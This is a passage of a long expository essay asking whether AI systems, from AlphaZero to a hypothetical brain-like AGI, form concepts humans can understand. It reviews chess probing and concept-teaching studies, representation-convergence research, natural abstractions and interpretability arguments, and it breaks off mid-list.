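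Alston and Pardey (2022) object in *Are Ideas Really Getting Harder to Find?* that Bloom and colleagues divide each year's growth by the number of researchers that year, even though a new crop variety may take decades to affect yields. This could seriously distort the results when research spending rises or falls sharply. But if spending grows steadily and the delay stays the same, the error is the same proportion every year, so it can't explain a steep fall in growth per researcher.

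The most serious challenge is *Growth is Getting Harder to Find, Not Ideas* (Fort, Goldschlag and colleagues, 2026), which followed American firms for 45 years and counted patents instead of inferring ideas from growth. Asterisk reports that the average firm's ratio of patents to research spending is 50% higher than in 1977, although the ratio varies too much to be sure of a real rise. Firms also produced three times as many breakthrough patents per dollar, meaning patents whose text was unlike earlier ones but similar to later ones. Fort and colleagues conclude that firms still find ideas but get less growth from them. *The Rising Returns to R&D* (2025) finds a similar pattern in manufacturing, where the returns to research rose between 1976 and 2018 but innovations seem to have become obsolete faster.

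Patents are also an imperfect count of ideas, because firms may have become keener to patent what they invent. A failure to bring ideas to market can't explain the result for chips, because the denser chips did reach the market. Fort and colleagues have a good case that the economy-wide slowdown doesn't prove a shortage of ideas, but the chip industry still needs 18 times as many researchers to keep the same pace. Economists haven't settled the question. *Generative Artificial Intelligence in Scientific Research* (2026) counts at least five measures of research productivity, which do not move together. In *What Does It Mean for Science to Slow Down?*, Ritter (2026) writes that many economists still think discoveries have become harder to make, while the White House's science office seems to blame the institutions that fund and carry out research.

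Even if Bloom and colleagues are right, the burden of knowledge may not be the main cause of the fall in research productivity. Physics could make transistors harder to shrink, however quickly engineers learn. *Balancing innovation and assimilation in research communities* (2026) gives a rough idea of how much the burden alone could slow progress. In the version of its model where researchers have to absorb the most, a larger community moves the frontier faster, so researchers spend more of their time catching up. The speed of progress then grows only with the square root of the number of researchers, so 18 times as many should make progress about four times as fast. In the chip industry, progress was no faster after that increase. If each step in the model stands for a fixed percentage improvement, the burden would therefore explain only part of the fall.

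### Measuring the gap

A simple way to check whether research is moving away from the public is to see whether its papers are getting harder to read. Cunningham and colleagues scored 17 million abstracts with the Flesch Reading Ease formula,

score = 206.835 − 84.6 × (syllables per word) − 1.015 × (words per sentence),

in which a higher score means an easier text. Scores fell gradually from 2000 and then dropped by an average of about 18% between 2020 and 2024. They fell long before that as well. In 2017 Pontus Plavén-Sigray and colleagues studied about 700,000 abstracts published since 1881, and found that 22% of those from 2015 scored below zero, which is harder than most college graduates can comfortably read, compared with 14% in 1960.

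Cunningham and colleagues think AI writing tools probably caused much of the recent drop. Abstracts with many of the words that AI models use unusually often, such as "groundbreaking" and "meticulous", scored 25 to 50% lower than those with few. Some of that difference arises because many of these words are long, which itself lowers the score.

The formula also doesn't measure whether a reader has the necessary concepts. Every word in "Let G be a group that acts on a ring" has one syllable, so the sentence scores 112, which is supposedly easy for a young child. Mathematics had some of the best readability scores of any field. Although falling scores are good evidence that scientists write worse prose than they used to, they are weak evidence of how far scientists' concepts have moved from common sense.

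Jargon is more relevant, since a technical term often stands for a concept the reader lacks. Adrian Barnett and Zoe Doubleday counted acronyms in more than 18 million abstracts and found that they rose from 0.4 per 100 words in 1956 to 4.1 in 2019. Most of the acronyms appeared fewer than ten times in the literature, so even specialists would have had to learn many of them for a single paper. But Plavén-Sigray and colleagues attribute part of the decline in readability to nontechnical jargon, words such as "robust" and "underlying" that are common in papers from every field.

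The public does not seem to know less science than it used to. In the US National Science Foundation's 2012 survey, 74% of adults knew that the Earth goes around the Sun, and people answered an average of 5.8 of nine factual questions correctly, about the same as in earlier years. The political scientist Jon Miller estimated that the share of American adults able to follow the science pages of a serious newspaper rose from about 10% in 1988 to 28% in 2008. If the gap between research and general knowledge has widened, it is because researchers' knowledge has grown faster than the public's.

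Surveys can't measure how far research has moved from general knowledge, because their questions cover science that is decades or centuries old. Amalric and Dehaene's quiz on advanced mathematics came closer to current research, but the non-mathematicians were already nearly guessing, so their scores could hardly be lower on a quiz about the mathematics of 2050.

### Knowing through other people

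People can use knowledge that they don't have themselves. A patient takes an antibiotic without knowing how it kills bacteria, and the doctor who prescribed it has probably never checked the original trials. The philosopher John Hardwig argued in 1985 that scientists depend on one another in the same way. His example was a physics paper with 99 authors on the lifetime of a type of subatomic particle. No single author could have done all the work, because some were experts on the equipment and others on the theory. Hardwig thought that either a person can know something without having the evidence for it, or the knowledge belongs to the group and not to any member. He also concluded that it is sometimes irrational for people to think for themselves, because an untrained person who insists on judging the evidence will usually do worse than one who trusts a good expert.

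Another philosopher, Philip Kitcher, asked in 1990 how a community should divide up its research. Suppose ten chemists want to find the structure of a molecule. One method has a 60% chance of working and another has a 40% chance, provided at least five people use it. If every chemist picks the better method, the community has a 60% chance of success. If they split evenly, the chance that at least one method works is 1 − (0.4 × 0.6), or 76%. Kitcher pointed out that ambition can produce this split. With all ten on the better method, each has about a 6% chance of making the discovery. If a chemist working alone on the other method would have a 10% chance, she has a selfish reason to switch. A community can therefore be more rational than its members, and a layperson who sees scientists pursuing rival theories shouldn't assume that something has gone wrong.

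A layperson who has to trust experts still needs a way to choose them. The philosopher Alvin Goldman wrote in 2001 that an expert's track record is often the best evidence. Few people can calculate when the next solar eclipse will happen, but anyone can go outside at the predicted minute and look. Someone who does this a few times has good reason to trust astronomers about eclipses without learning any astronomy.

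Checking predictions can also expose people who only seem to be experts. Philip Tetlock collected tens of thousands of forecasts from 284 people who commented or advised on politics and economics for a living, and found that despite their credentials and confidence, on average they did little better than chance.

Agreement among experts is useful when there is no prediction to check, but only if the experts judge at least partly for themselves. Suppose each of three experts is right 70% of the time. If they decide independently, the majority is right 78% of the time. If two of them copy the third, asking all three is no better than asking one. Outsiders can't easily tell whether experts judged independently, because experts who trained together and read the same journals may repeat a mistake without deliberately copying anyone, as group theorists did for decades with the flaw in Walter's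 proof.

These checks work better in some fields than in others. A track record is useful for judging weather forecasters, whose predictions are tested every day. It can't help anyone choose between interpretations of quantum mechanics, which make almost the same predictions, or judge Mochizuki's disputed proof of the abc conjecture, which makes none. A layperson can see that most number theorists outside Mochizuki's circle remain unconvinced, but would find it hard to tell how many of them have studied the proof and how many are relying on Scholze and Stix.

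## What grandmasters could learn from AlphaZero

The best chess player in the world has no stronger person to learn from, but can still watch stronger machines play. AlphaZero, which the AI company DeepMind introduced in 2017, beat the strongest earlier chess programs, which could already beat every human. Those programs relied heavily on chess knowledge that experts had written into them. AlphaZero was given only the rules, began by moving at random, and improved by playing against itself, without using any human games.

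AlphaZero also practised far more than a person could. In *Acquisition of chess knowledge in AlphaZero*, McGrath, Kapishnikov and colleagues (2022) examined versions of the program that had learned from about four billion positions, counting repeats. Someone who studied one position per second for eight hours a day would need almost 400 years to see that many. If practice leads a learner away from human concepts, AlphaZero is a good place to look for the effect.

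### Finding human concepts with a probe

AlphaZero combines a neural network with a search program. Given a position, the network estimates who will win and assigns each move a probability. The search explores promising moves and replies, using the network to evaluate the resulting positions. McGrath and colleagues studied only the network, which passes each position through 20 blocks of artificial neurons. Each block turns the position into a long list of numbers, called activations, none of which has a label such as "king safety".

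A linear probe is a way to check whether a human concept is there anyway. To look for the concept of having both bishops, McGrath and colleagues took tens of thousands of positions from human games and had a short program work out whether the player to move had both bishops. They recorded the network's activations at one block, then looked for weights that would make

w₁ × activation 1 + w₂ × activation 2 + …

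high when the player had both bishops and low otherwise, while keeping most of the weights at zero. Finally, they tested the formula on other positions. The network itself doesn't change during any of this. They repeated the procedure for more than a hundred concepts, at every block and at many stages of training.

If a probe works on the trained network but not on an untrained one or on the board itself, training has made the concept easier to read off. This happened for many human concepts, including whether a player faces checkmate on the next move. Many probes did badly for roughly the first 32,000 of the network's million training steps and then improved quickly.

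A probe can also pick up information that the network never uses. McGrath and colleagues therefore tried to predict AlphaZero's estimate of who was winning from a few human concepts. Material (the total value of each side's pieces) and control of space improved the predictions from about training step 2,000. King safety, threats and mobility began to help after step 8,000 but became important only from about step 32,000. After step 128,000, the piece values that best predicted AlphaZero's estimates were close to those in beginners' books, where a queen is worth about nine pawns.

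Vladimir Kramnik, a former world champion and one of the paper's authors, watched versions from different stages play one another before he saw these results. The version from step 32,000 won all 100 games against the one from step 16,000, which Kramnik attributed to its understanding of material. He thought the main improvement by step 64,000 was in king safety, and that the version from step 128,000 was much better at telling which attacks would succeed. His account fits the measurements well.

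AlphaZero did not retrace the history of human chess, however. Nearly all recorded games from before 1800 start with the same move, advancing the king's pawn two squares. Players gradually tried others, and by the end of the twentieth century their first moves were about as varied as if they chose evenly among four. AlphaZero started by playing all 20 possible first moves and narrowed them down to the equivalent of about seven. McGrath and colleagues point out that the comparison isn't quite fair, because the human records come from fairly strong players, while AlphaZero's include its time as a beginner.

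Separate training runs of AlphaZero also produced different opening preferences. In the Ruy Lopez opening, Black has two main defences that many experts now consider equally good. Two runs gave one defence a probability of about 90%, and two other runs gave the other defence a probability nearly as high. The same learning procedure and amount of practice can therefore lead to different habits, at least where neither option is clearly better.

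Probes can find only the concepts that researchers think to look for. When McGrath and colleagues instead broke the activations down into recurring patterns without human labels, they could not explain most of the patterns in the later blocks. They also found that as AlphaZero became stronger, its activations matched a conventional chess program's scores for two human concepts, threats and material, less closely. AlphaZero may have replaced the program's simple formulas with something better, but a probe can't show what that is.

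### From a list of numbers to a chess puzzle

In *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero*, Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2025) looked for concepts that AlphaZero has and people lack. They assumed that a concept corresponds to a list of weights, like those in a probe. Training a probe requires examples that a person has labelled, and nobody can label examples of an unknown concept, so Schut and colleagues used AlphaZero's preferences instead of human labels.

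The researchers began with positions where two versions of AlphaZero, 75 rating points apart, disagreed about the best move, because whatever the stronger version had learned most recently was likely to be subtle. For each position, they compared the sequence of moves AlphaZero's search preferred with worse sequences it had considered. They then looked for weights that gave the preferred sequence a higher score than the worse ones at every step.

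Many sets of weights would do this, so Schut and colleagues chose the set with the smallest total size, ignoring minus signs. Suppose the network had only three activations, with values of 2, 5 and 1 after the preferred move and 2, 1 and 4 after a worse one. Weights of 0, 1 and 0 give scores of 5 and 1. Weights of 0, 1 and −1 also separate the two moves, but their total size is 2 instead of 1. Preferring small totals leaves most weights at zero, which makes the concept "sparse" and removes irrelevant information. The problem is also convex, so a computer can find the best solution without getting stuck on one that is only better than its close neighbours.

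Most of the candidates were probably useless or already familiar, so Schut and colleagues filtered them for teachability. For each candidate, they collected other positions where the same weights favoured AlphaZero's plan. Their student was an earlier version of AlphaZero that chose the same move as the finished program in less than 20% of these positions. They trained it on some of the positions, tested it on the rest, and counted the concept as teachable if the student improved. This filter removed 97.6% of the candidates. For those that remained, a short course of examples could improve the student as much as 10,000 to 250,000 further steps of self-play.

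The second filter was for novelty. Schut and colleagues ran positions from AlphaZero's games and from grandmasters' games through the network, and found the main directions in which the activations varied in each set. They kept a concept only if they could rebuild its weights more accurately from the directions in AlphaZero's games than from those in the grandmasters' games, however many directions they used. This removed 27.1% of the remaining candidates. Of every thousand original candidates, about 17 would pass both filters.

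A concept is therefore "novel" if it fits AlphaZero's games better than human ones. A grandmaster may already understand such a concept if it seldom comes up or rarely works against human opponents. In the block of the network where Schut and colleagues found many of their concepts, AlphaZero's games varied in 8,269 independent directions and human games in 7,857. The extra 5% is a reason to look for new concepts there, but some of it could come from unfamiliar positions rather than unfamiliar ideas.

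### Four world champions

Schut and colleagues tested the surviving concepts on four grandmasters, all current or former world champions. Each grandmaster first tried to find the best move in four puzzles for each of three or four concepts. They then studied the same puzzles with AlphaZero's preferred moves and replies, but without explanation in words. Finally, they tried new puzzles based on the same concepts. Nobody told them which puzzles shared a concept. An answer counted as correct if it matched AlphaZero's.

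| Grandmaster | Correct before studying AlphaZero's solutions | Correct on new puzzles afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 2 | 4 of 12 | 7 of 12 |
| 3 | 3 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 4 | 6 of 16 | 7 of 15 |

Together, the grandmasters went from 25% correct to 47%. Their scores rose on eight of the 13 concepts, stayed the same on three and fell on two.

One of the concepts involves a quiet move that improves White's position and prepares a surprising sacrifice later. In one puzzle, the grandmaster moved a bishop to e3, a sensible developing move. AlphaZero first puts the bishop on g5, inviting Black to chase it away by advancing a pawn to h6, and then retreats it to e3. This seems to waste a move, but the pawn on h6 leaves Black's king slightly exposed after castling. A few moves later, White gives up the queen, worth nine points by the usual count, for a knight and a bishop, worth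 six together, and continues to develop. White is better in the resulting position, but would be losing if Black's pawn were still on h7.

Another puzzle for the same concept looks different. White makes a modest queen move to d2 and, in one continuation, later sacrifices a pawn by pushing it from in front of the white king. The grandmaster called the queen move useful but said the later pawn advance was "not natural". The grandmaster solved none of the concept's four puzzles at first, then two of the four new ones.

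Chess players already know about provoking weaknesses and sacrificing material for a long-term advantage. The new part seems to be knowing when to combine them. Schut and colleagues admit that it isn't clear exactly what the two positions have in common. If the grandmaster did learn the concept, it was through examples and corrections, much as a trainee learns to sex chicks from live birds. A machine's concept is human-recognizable if some person could identify, name and use it after reasonable study. On this evidence, a person can sometimes use this concept, but nobody has properly named it.

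### Did they learn the concepts?

From AlphaZero's solutions, the grandmasters may have learned something more general than the 13 concepts, namely that the obvious move was often wrong and a strange-looking one might be right. Schut and colleagues acknowledge this possibility. They think it matters less for players this strong, who are always looking for hidden ideas, but they can't tell how large the effect was.

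A control group could have helped, but the paper's main text describes none. Some grandmasters could have studied puzzles from AlphaZero's games unrelated to the concepts in the final test, and others could have taken both tests without studying any solutions. The network students did have such a comparison, and those trained on concept puzzles improved more than those trained on random positions from AlphaZero's games. But they also improved more at choosing moves in random positions, so even the networks learned something from the puzzles besides the intended concept.

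The numbers are also small. Schut and colleagues report an average gain of 0.85 puzzles per concept with a standard error of 0.12, which would put the gain seven standard errors above zero. That standard error looks too small. Scores rose on eight concepts and fell on two, for a total gain of 11 puzzles. With those figures, the usual formula gives a standard error of at least 0.32, which would put the gain at most about 2.7 standard errors above zero. This is still reasonable evidence that the players got better at matching AlphaZero's moves, though it doesn't show why.

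Even if the grandmasters did learn the concepts, the study can't show that people could learn everything AlphaZero knows. The teachability filter had already removed any concept that a weaker version of AlphaZero couldn't learn from examples, and a person is unlikely to learn a concept that can't pass from one AlphaZero to another. The 97.6% figure also doesn't measure how much of AlphaZero's knowledge is beyond people, because some candidates applied to only one position and others were probably already familiar to people or to the student. The method would also miss any concept that doesn't correspond to a simple list of weights.

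The result is evidence against the stronger claim that humans cannot understand anything a superhuman player knows beyond human chess. The best human players seem able to learn some of it after a fairly short period of study. The grandmasters still missed more than half of the final puzzles, but they had limited time and could not check what AlphaZero would have played against a different reply.

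### Go after AlphaGo

Go players have had longer to learn from machines, and far more of them have. In 2016 DeepMind's program AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol, one of the world's best players. Its 37th move in the second game surprised Lee and the commentators, and players still discuss it. Professionals later began training with strong Go programs.

*Superhuman Artificial Intelligence Can Improve Human Decision Making by Increasing Novelty* (2023) analyzed more than 5.8 million moves by professional Go players between 1950 and 2021. It used a superhuman program to compare the chance of winning after each human move with the chance after the program's own choice. Professionals made significantly better decisions after superhuman programs arrived. They also played more moves that nobody had played before in the same situation, and these new moves became associated with better decisions.

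A professional could improve on this measure by memorizing a program's usual openings without knowing why they work, and training may have improved in other ways at the same time. Memorization is a less likely explanation in the grandmaster study, because its final puzzles were new to the players. The Go study is better evidence that people benefit in real competition, where they have to find surprising moves without being told that one exists. Together, the two studies make it likely that human experts can extend their concepts by learning from a stronger machine, although neither measures how far they could extend them.

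### Clearer, then stranger?

Chris Olah, who studies the inner workings of neural networks, once drew a curve of how understandable networks would be as they became more capable. *Chris Olah's views on AGI safety* (2019), a post by the AI safety researcher Evan Hubinger, describes it. Very simple models are easy to understand. Somewhat stronger ones are confusing because they use muddled substitutes for the concepts they need but can't fully represent. As models approach human ability, their concepts become clearer and more like human ones. Beyond that point, the concepts remain clear but become alien.

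Olah drew the curve as a rough intuition and has warned people not to take it too seriously. He had noticed that the image-recognition network InceptionV1 was easier to understand than the older and less accurate AlexNet. But *is the valley of confused abstractions real* discusses a later study of image networks called *Scale Alone Does not Improve Mechanistic Interpretability in Vision Models*. If that title is right, networks don't automatically become easier to understand as they approach human ability.

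AlphaZero offers some support for the end of the curve, since its match with human scores for threats and material improved and then declined as it got stronger. *Exploring Human-AI Conceptual Alignment through the Prism of Chess* (Lomasov, Goldfeder and colleagues, 2025) reports what looks like a sharper decline across the layers of a different network, which plays at grandmaster level without any search. They probed it for six human concepts, including the knight outpost, a square deep in enemy territory where pawns can't easily chase a knight away. Their best probes were about 80–85% accurate in the early layers but usually only 50–65% accurate by layer 15 of 18.

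Lomasov and colleagues conclude that the network becomes less human-like as it becomes more capable. But they compared layers of one network, not weaker networks with stronger ones. The last layers select a move, and may drop information that earlier layers have used. A person who has decided to move a knight no longer needs to think about why the square was good. McGrath and colleagues' comparison is more relevant to Olah's curve because they followed one network as it improved.

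Lomasov and colleagues also tested positions from Chess960, a variant in which the back-row pieces start in a shuffled order. Probes trained on ordinary chess became less accurate, falling from 84% to 72% for knight outposts. This suggests that the network's version of an outpost is tied to familiar positions. Lomasov and colleagues take the drop as a sign that the network memorizes patterns and doesn't understand principles. But human masters also rely on familiar positions, and they lose most of their memory advantage when the pieces are placed at random. Relying on familiar positions is therefore compatible with having chess concepts.

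Studies of vision give a mixed answer too. In 2022 Manoj Kumar and colleagues compared image-recognition networks with people's judgments of which of two distorted pictures looked more like the original. Agreement rose with the networks' accuracy up to a point and then fell, roughly following Olah's curve. In 2023 Lukas Muttenthaler and colleagues compared networks with people at picking the odd one out of three objects. They found that a network's size made almost no difference to agreement, while its training data and the task it had learned mattered much more. Accuracy alone is therefore a poor guide to whether a network sees things as people do.

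### Do networks agree with one another?

Huh, Cheung and colleagues (2024), in *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, predict that networks will become more alike as they improve. They argue that networks with different designs, training data and goals are converging on one statistical model of reality. The name comes from Plato's cave, whose prisoners see only shadows of the real world. Photographs and sentences are like two sets of shadows of the same objects, so a network that learns enough from either should end up with a similar model. (The natural abstraction hypothesis is a related claim about the concepts that any capable learner would find.)

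To compare two networks, Huh and colleagues check which items each one treats as similar. If six of the ten pictures that one network places closest to a photograph of a beagle are also among the other network's ten closest, the networks overlap by 60%. Among 78 vision models, those that did well on more tasks also agreed more with one another. In a comparison using captions and the pictures they described, language models that predicted text better agreed more with vision models.

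Huh and colleagues' main explanation is that far fewer sets of concepts are good enough for a thousand tasks than for one. A network that only has to tell cats from cars could rely on wheels, but one that also has to recognize kittens, toy cars and veterinary surgeries needs something closer to the ordinary concept of a cat. They extend the argument to brains, which face many of the same problems, and cite evidence that networks' activations partly match brain activity. An important limit, they note, is that different senses carry different information. Someone who only touched objects could learn their shapes but not their colours.

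Part of the apparent convergence came from how researchers measured it. *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Gröger, Wen and Brbić, 2026) shows that large networks can look similar by chance. On some measures, longer lists of activations produce higher scores even when the networks have nothing in common. Researchers also often compare every layer of one network with every layer of another and report the best match. Two 12-layer networks offer 144 chances of a lucky match, while two 48-layer networks offer 2,304.

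Gröger and colleagues estimated the effect of chance by shuffling the items, so that a picture of a beagle might be paired with a caption about a bridge, and recalculating the scores. After this correction, most of the convergence in overall structure disappeared. Networks still matched on which items were close neighbours, but not on how far apart those neighbours were. *Representation Alignment Rests on Linear Structure* (2026) likewise finds that better performance is linked to greater similarity only when similarity is measured by shared neighbours.

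Some agreement remains, but it is modest. Two networks can both place beagles next to foxhounds and still organize the rest of the world differently. *The Concept of Representation in ML* (2026) adds the philosophical objection that a correlation doesn't settle what a representation is about. If part of a network responds to dogs, and also to foxes in bad light, it might represent dogs, with occasional errors, or anything that looks like a dog. Two networks could match closely without anyone knowing which of these they represent. The paper suggests looking at how a network uses a representation in a task, which is closer to what Schut and colleagues did when they taught a concept to a student network and checked its moves.

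These comparisons also use photographs that people chose to take and captions that people wrote, so some of the agreement may come from human concepts already in the data. Since they mostly involve familiar things such as dogs and buildings, they provide little evidence about concepts like a quantum state. AlphaZero is better evidence that a system can reach human concepts independently, because it learned about material and king safety without human examples.

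### How AlphaZero differs from a brain

AlphaZero is still a poor stand-in for a person who has practised for 400 years. Its network passes a position through a series of blocks in one direction, whereas the brain is full of loops. In training, an algorithm calculates how to adjust every connection to reduce the error on 4,096 positions at a time, and neuroscientists don't know whether the brain does anything similar. A person can also learn a useful idea from a single game.

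AlphaZero has no close equivalent of the small human working memory either. One of its blocks produces 16,384 activations, and the next block can use them all at once. A grandmaster can relate only about four things in one step, so he or she has to group the pieces of a position into chunks and templates. This limit probably pushes people towards compact concepts that are easy to name, which AlphaZero needs much less. AlphaZero also never has to explain a move to a pupil, and it can't draw on knowledge of traps or sieges from outside chess.

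AlphaZero therefore differs from a grandmaster in its learning algorithm and experience, as well as in how long it practised. These differences make its rediscovery of human concepts more impressive, because the game itself must have done much to shape them. But they also make its unfamiliar concepts harder to interpret, because nobody can tell whether they come from longer practice or from a different kind of learner.

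## Would a brain-like AGI drift away from human concepts?

A brain-like AGI would be a better stand-in for a human learner than AlphaZero, because it would learn and reason on the same principles as a person. It could also practise for far longer than any person does. The case for expecting its concepts to drift away from human ones has four steps:

1. Human learning already gives specialists concepts that laypeople can't follow.
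2. A brain-like AGI could learn for longer than a person, think faster, study every specialty, and perhaps hold more in working memory.
3. Nothing in the learning algorithm would stop its stock of concepts from growing.
4. Its concepts would therefore leave human ones behind.

The first premise is clearly true, but it is about concepts that some people have, so it doesn't show that there are concepts no person could grasp.

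### More experience or a bigger memory

Byrnes expects brain-like AGIs to run at 10 to 100 times human speed. At 100 times, a forty-year career would take less than five months. The gain would be largest in subjects like mathematics, where a learner can check its own work without waiting for a patient to recover or a tree to grow. Engineers could also copy a trained AGI and have each copy learn a different specialty. Whether the copies could merge what they learned is less certain, because each would have revised its own unlabelled store of concepts. They might have to teach one another, as people do.

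More experience would probably give an AGI mostly concepts that people could learn but haven't yet been trained in. It might need the equivalent of a thousand years to discover a concept that a person could then learn from it in one year. The exception would be a concept that requires too much prior learning. Someone who first had to master six fields, at ten years each, would need sixty years before starting on the concept itself. Better theories can shorten this preparation, as calculus did, so it is hard to say whether experience alone would ever give an AGI a concept that no human could learn.

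A larger working memory is a clearer threat to shared concepts. A machine that could relate thirty variables in one step, instead of about four, would have less need to group them into chunks, and people would struggle to follow its reasoning even on paper. For variables with two values each, finding the size of a five-way interaction takes 31 subtractions, and each extra variable roughly doubles the work. At five seconds per subtraction, a ten-way interaction takes 1,023 subtractions, or about an hour and a half, and a thirty-way interaction takes more than a billion, or about 170 years of nonstop work. A computer could do the arithmetic, but the person would get the answer without much sense of why it was right. Some relations among thirty variables can be worked out with shortcuts, but nobody knows how many important ones can't.

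The third premise is partly right. Many causes of human plateaus, such as ageing and boredom, need not affect a machine. Others would, including slow feedback and subjects with little left to learn. Byrnes also expects any brain-like AGI to learn continually, with no point at which training ends and use begins. If it believed that raising the price of something reduces demand for it, then read that minimum wages often don't cause unemployment, it would revise its concepts to reconcile the two and build on the revision from then on. He compares a person without this ability to someone who can't remember any new events.

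The argument is weakest in its final step, because a mind can add concepts without losing its old ones. Physicists keep the everyday concept of heat alongside the scientific one. An AGI that still dealt with cups, debts and people would have similar reasons to keep those concepts, and it would need them to talk to anyone. But a shared vocabulary only has to cover what the AGI talks about, so the AGI could still think in other concepts. A person might therefore recognize some of its world model and not understand the rest.

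### Dogs, pawns and exotic physics

Del Rivo, in *Will AGI Learn Alien Concepts?*, gives three reasons an AGI might form unfamiliar concepts. There may be many workable ways to divide up the world, and the one people use partly reflects human needs. Unfamiliar concepts may be more useful for a particular task. And the world may be very different from our everyday picture of it, so a more accurate model may be stranger. The extra effort of using such a model can favour familiar concepts, since nobody needs quantum mechanics to work out where a cannonball will land, but Del Rivo expects this effort to matter less as systems become more capable.

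These pressures probably have the least effect on perceptual concepts, such as dogs, tables and roundness. Once a system can pick out the same animals as people do, it may find no better way to recognize a dog than by the features people already use. People have not needed a new concept of a dog since ancient Greece, even though physicists have replaced the Greeks' theories of matter.

To pick out the same animals as people, a system has to agree with them on unusual cases as well as ordinary ones. *Convergent Abstraction Hypothesis* discusses image-recognition networks that agree with people about ordinary photographs of apples. A barely visible change to the pixels can make such a network confident that an apple is a toaster, so its concept of an apple only seemed to match the human one. Fort and colleagues trained networks to give consistent answers when given the same image at several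 resolutions. Fooling these networks took changes that made sense to people, such as turning an elephant green and adding spikes to make a network classify it as a dinosaur.

The essay compares the way minds form concepts to evolution. Sharks and dolphins have similar shapes because both need to swim fast, but squid, which have no backbone, evolved a different way to do it. Minds may likewise reach the same concepts only if they have similar designs, surroundings and aims. If so, a brain-like AGI is more likely than most other kinds of AI to share human perceptual concepts, provided it has similar senses. One that relied on sonar might divide a room into different objects than a person would.

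Del Rivo thinks theoretical concepts, such as those of physics and mathematics, would very probably become alien. People keep replacing these concepts with better ones, and a more capable system would presumably continue doing so. This seems right. These concepts are also the most likely to take a long time to learn, because each tends to depend on others.

Special-purpose concepts are a different case. Nobody would call a piece of wood a pawn without having chess in mind, and Del Rivo expects an AGI to invent many such concepts for activities people have never thought about. But a pawn takes only a minute to explain to someone who knows what a game is. An AGI's special-purpose concepts might be just as easy to learn one at a time, if people could understand what they were for. The difficulty would come from their number and from purposes that depended on unfamiliar theories.

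### Does the world supply the concepts?

The AI safety researcher John Wentworth is more optimistic. He argues in *Testing the Natural Abstraction Hypothesis* that the world itself largely determines which concepts are useful. For example, collisions in a box of gas quickly scramble almost all information about how individual molecules move, so predicting the gas's effect on anything far away requires only a few quantities, such as its temperature, pressure and volume. The natural abstraction hypothesis is that most systems have short summaries of this kind, that human concepts usually correspond to them, and that a wide variety of minds would learn roughly the same ones.

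Wentworth doesn't expect all minds to have the same concepts. People on an island near the equator may have no concept of snow, but they could easily learn it if they saw some. He likewise expects an AI's new concepts to be unfamiliar to people but of a kind they can understand.

He also allows for summaries too large for a human brain, such as the DNA that trees of one species share. No one could memorize it, but anyone can refer to it, ask what it predicts and plan how to measure it. Similarly, people might be able to name and discuss a machine's concept even if they could use it only with a computer's help.

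Some readers of Wentworth's proposal objected that even human concepts vary too much. Traditional Polynesian navigators track a voyage by imagining a third island and following its position relative to the stars. Some Western anthropologists thought this island was an emergency refuge, although it doesn't always exist, and the navigators found Western maps just as baffling. Another reader pointed out that some ancient cultures had no concept of zero, and that people today may lack concepts just as basic. These are good objections to the idea that all minds end up with the same concepts, but they are weaker evidence that people can't learn one another's concepts, since the anthropologists eventually worked out what the third island was for.

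Wentworth and Lorell (2025), in *Natural Latents*, prove when one mind's concept must be recoverable from another's. Suppose that Alice and Bob make the same predictions about two parts of the world, such as two well-separated pockets of gas in one container. Alice explains the connection between them with the concept of temperature. Her concept is a "natural latent" if it meets two conditions:

- **Mediation:** once Alice knows the temperature, studying one pocket tells her nothing more about the other.
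- **Redundancy:** Alice can work out the temperature from either pocket alone.

Temperature comes very close to meeting both conditions. Suppose Bob uses some other concept that also accounts for everything that connects the pockets. His concept must include anything he could learn from either pocket alone, because the pockets have that in common. It therefore includes the temperature, whatever he calls it. Wentworth and Lorell also prove that no other kind of concept comes with this guarantee, and that small errors in meeting the conditions cause only small errors in the result.

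If Alice is a person and Bob is an AGI, the theorem guarantees that the AGI's concepts contain temperature, but not that the person can express the AGI's concepts in her own terms. For that, the AGI's concept would have to be natural, and her own concepts would have to explain the same connection and give the same predictions. An AGI with better physics than any human would predict things that people could not, so the theorem doesn't apply there. The theorem is therefore better evidence that human concepts would survive inside an AGI than that people would recognize the AGI's new ones.

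*An Ontology of Representations* suggests that even a system that learned from every kind of scientific data would observe the world through instruments that people designed to fit their own theories. The essay also questions whether better theories always preserve old concepts, citing Newton's and Einstein's concepts of mass. Physicists may never find a single set of concepts that works at every scale, and may only have different theories that each work well at their own scale.

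The evidence from today's networks is also less settled than it first appeared. *From Plato to Aristotle* (Shi, Han and colleagues, 2026) shows that the correction for chance by Gröger and colleagues can itself remove the signs of convergence in overall structure when researchers apply it to the best match among many pairs of layers. Networks may therefore be converging in overall structure after all. *What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (2026) adds that the measures that still showed convergence after the correction differ from those that didn't in two ways at once: whether they look at close neighbours or the whole collection, and whether they compare which items are near each other or exact distances.

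### A world model in a consistent format

Even if an AGI had many unfamiliar concepts, people might be able to read them if it stored them in an orderly way. Thane Ruthenis argues for this in *World-Model Interpretability Is All We Need*, based partly on Wentworth's hypothesis and partly on how the parts of a mind work together. The facts a planner will need can't be predicted, so it has to be able to look up any concept in the world model. This is much easier if all the concepts are in the same format. Ruthenis suggests that researchers who worked out that format could decode the whole world model at once instead of one concept at a time.

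Ruthenis also expects an AGI to keep its knowledge in one place. A system that plays chess and argues with people could store the two skills separately until it had to argue with someone during a game. A player upset by the argument may then play worse, so facts about one activity matter to the other.

Ruthenis admits that current systems don't seem to have a unified world model. When researchers edited a language model to place the Eiffel Tower in Rome, the model answered questions about the tower accordingly but didn't mention it when asked about Rome. Ruthenis thinks researchers may have missed the unified world model, or that one may appear only in more capable systems. Both are possible, but the existing evidence is against a unified model. Ruthenis also doesn't expect a system's heuristics, its learned rules of thumb, to have a consistent format, so researchers would still have to decode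 them one by one.

A bigger problem is that a consistent format doesn't make the contents easy to understand. The first proof of the Riemann hypothesis was entirely in Lean, which made it easier to shorten safely but didn't help anyone understand it. Ruthenis's approach could likewise make a world model much easier to search and simplify, but people would still have a lot to learn before they understood it.

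### Byrnes's four difficulties

Byrnes supports research on reading machines' minds but doesn't think people should rely on it to make a brain-like AGI safe. In *New version of “Intro to Brain-Like-AGI Safety”*, he writes that he added a section on this because several people had told him it would solve the whole problem. His section in *“Learning from scratch” in the brain* accepts that people might be able to understand any given entry in the world model if they had enough time. He then gives four difficulties:

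1. Some entries may resist description, like the thousands of small habits that make a salesperson charismatic.
2. There would be millions of entries, and understanding even one might take careful study.
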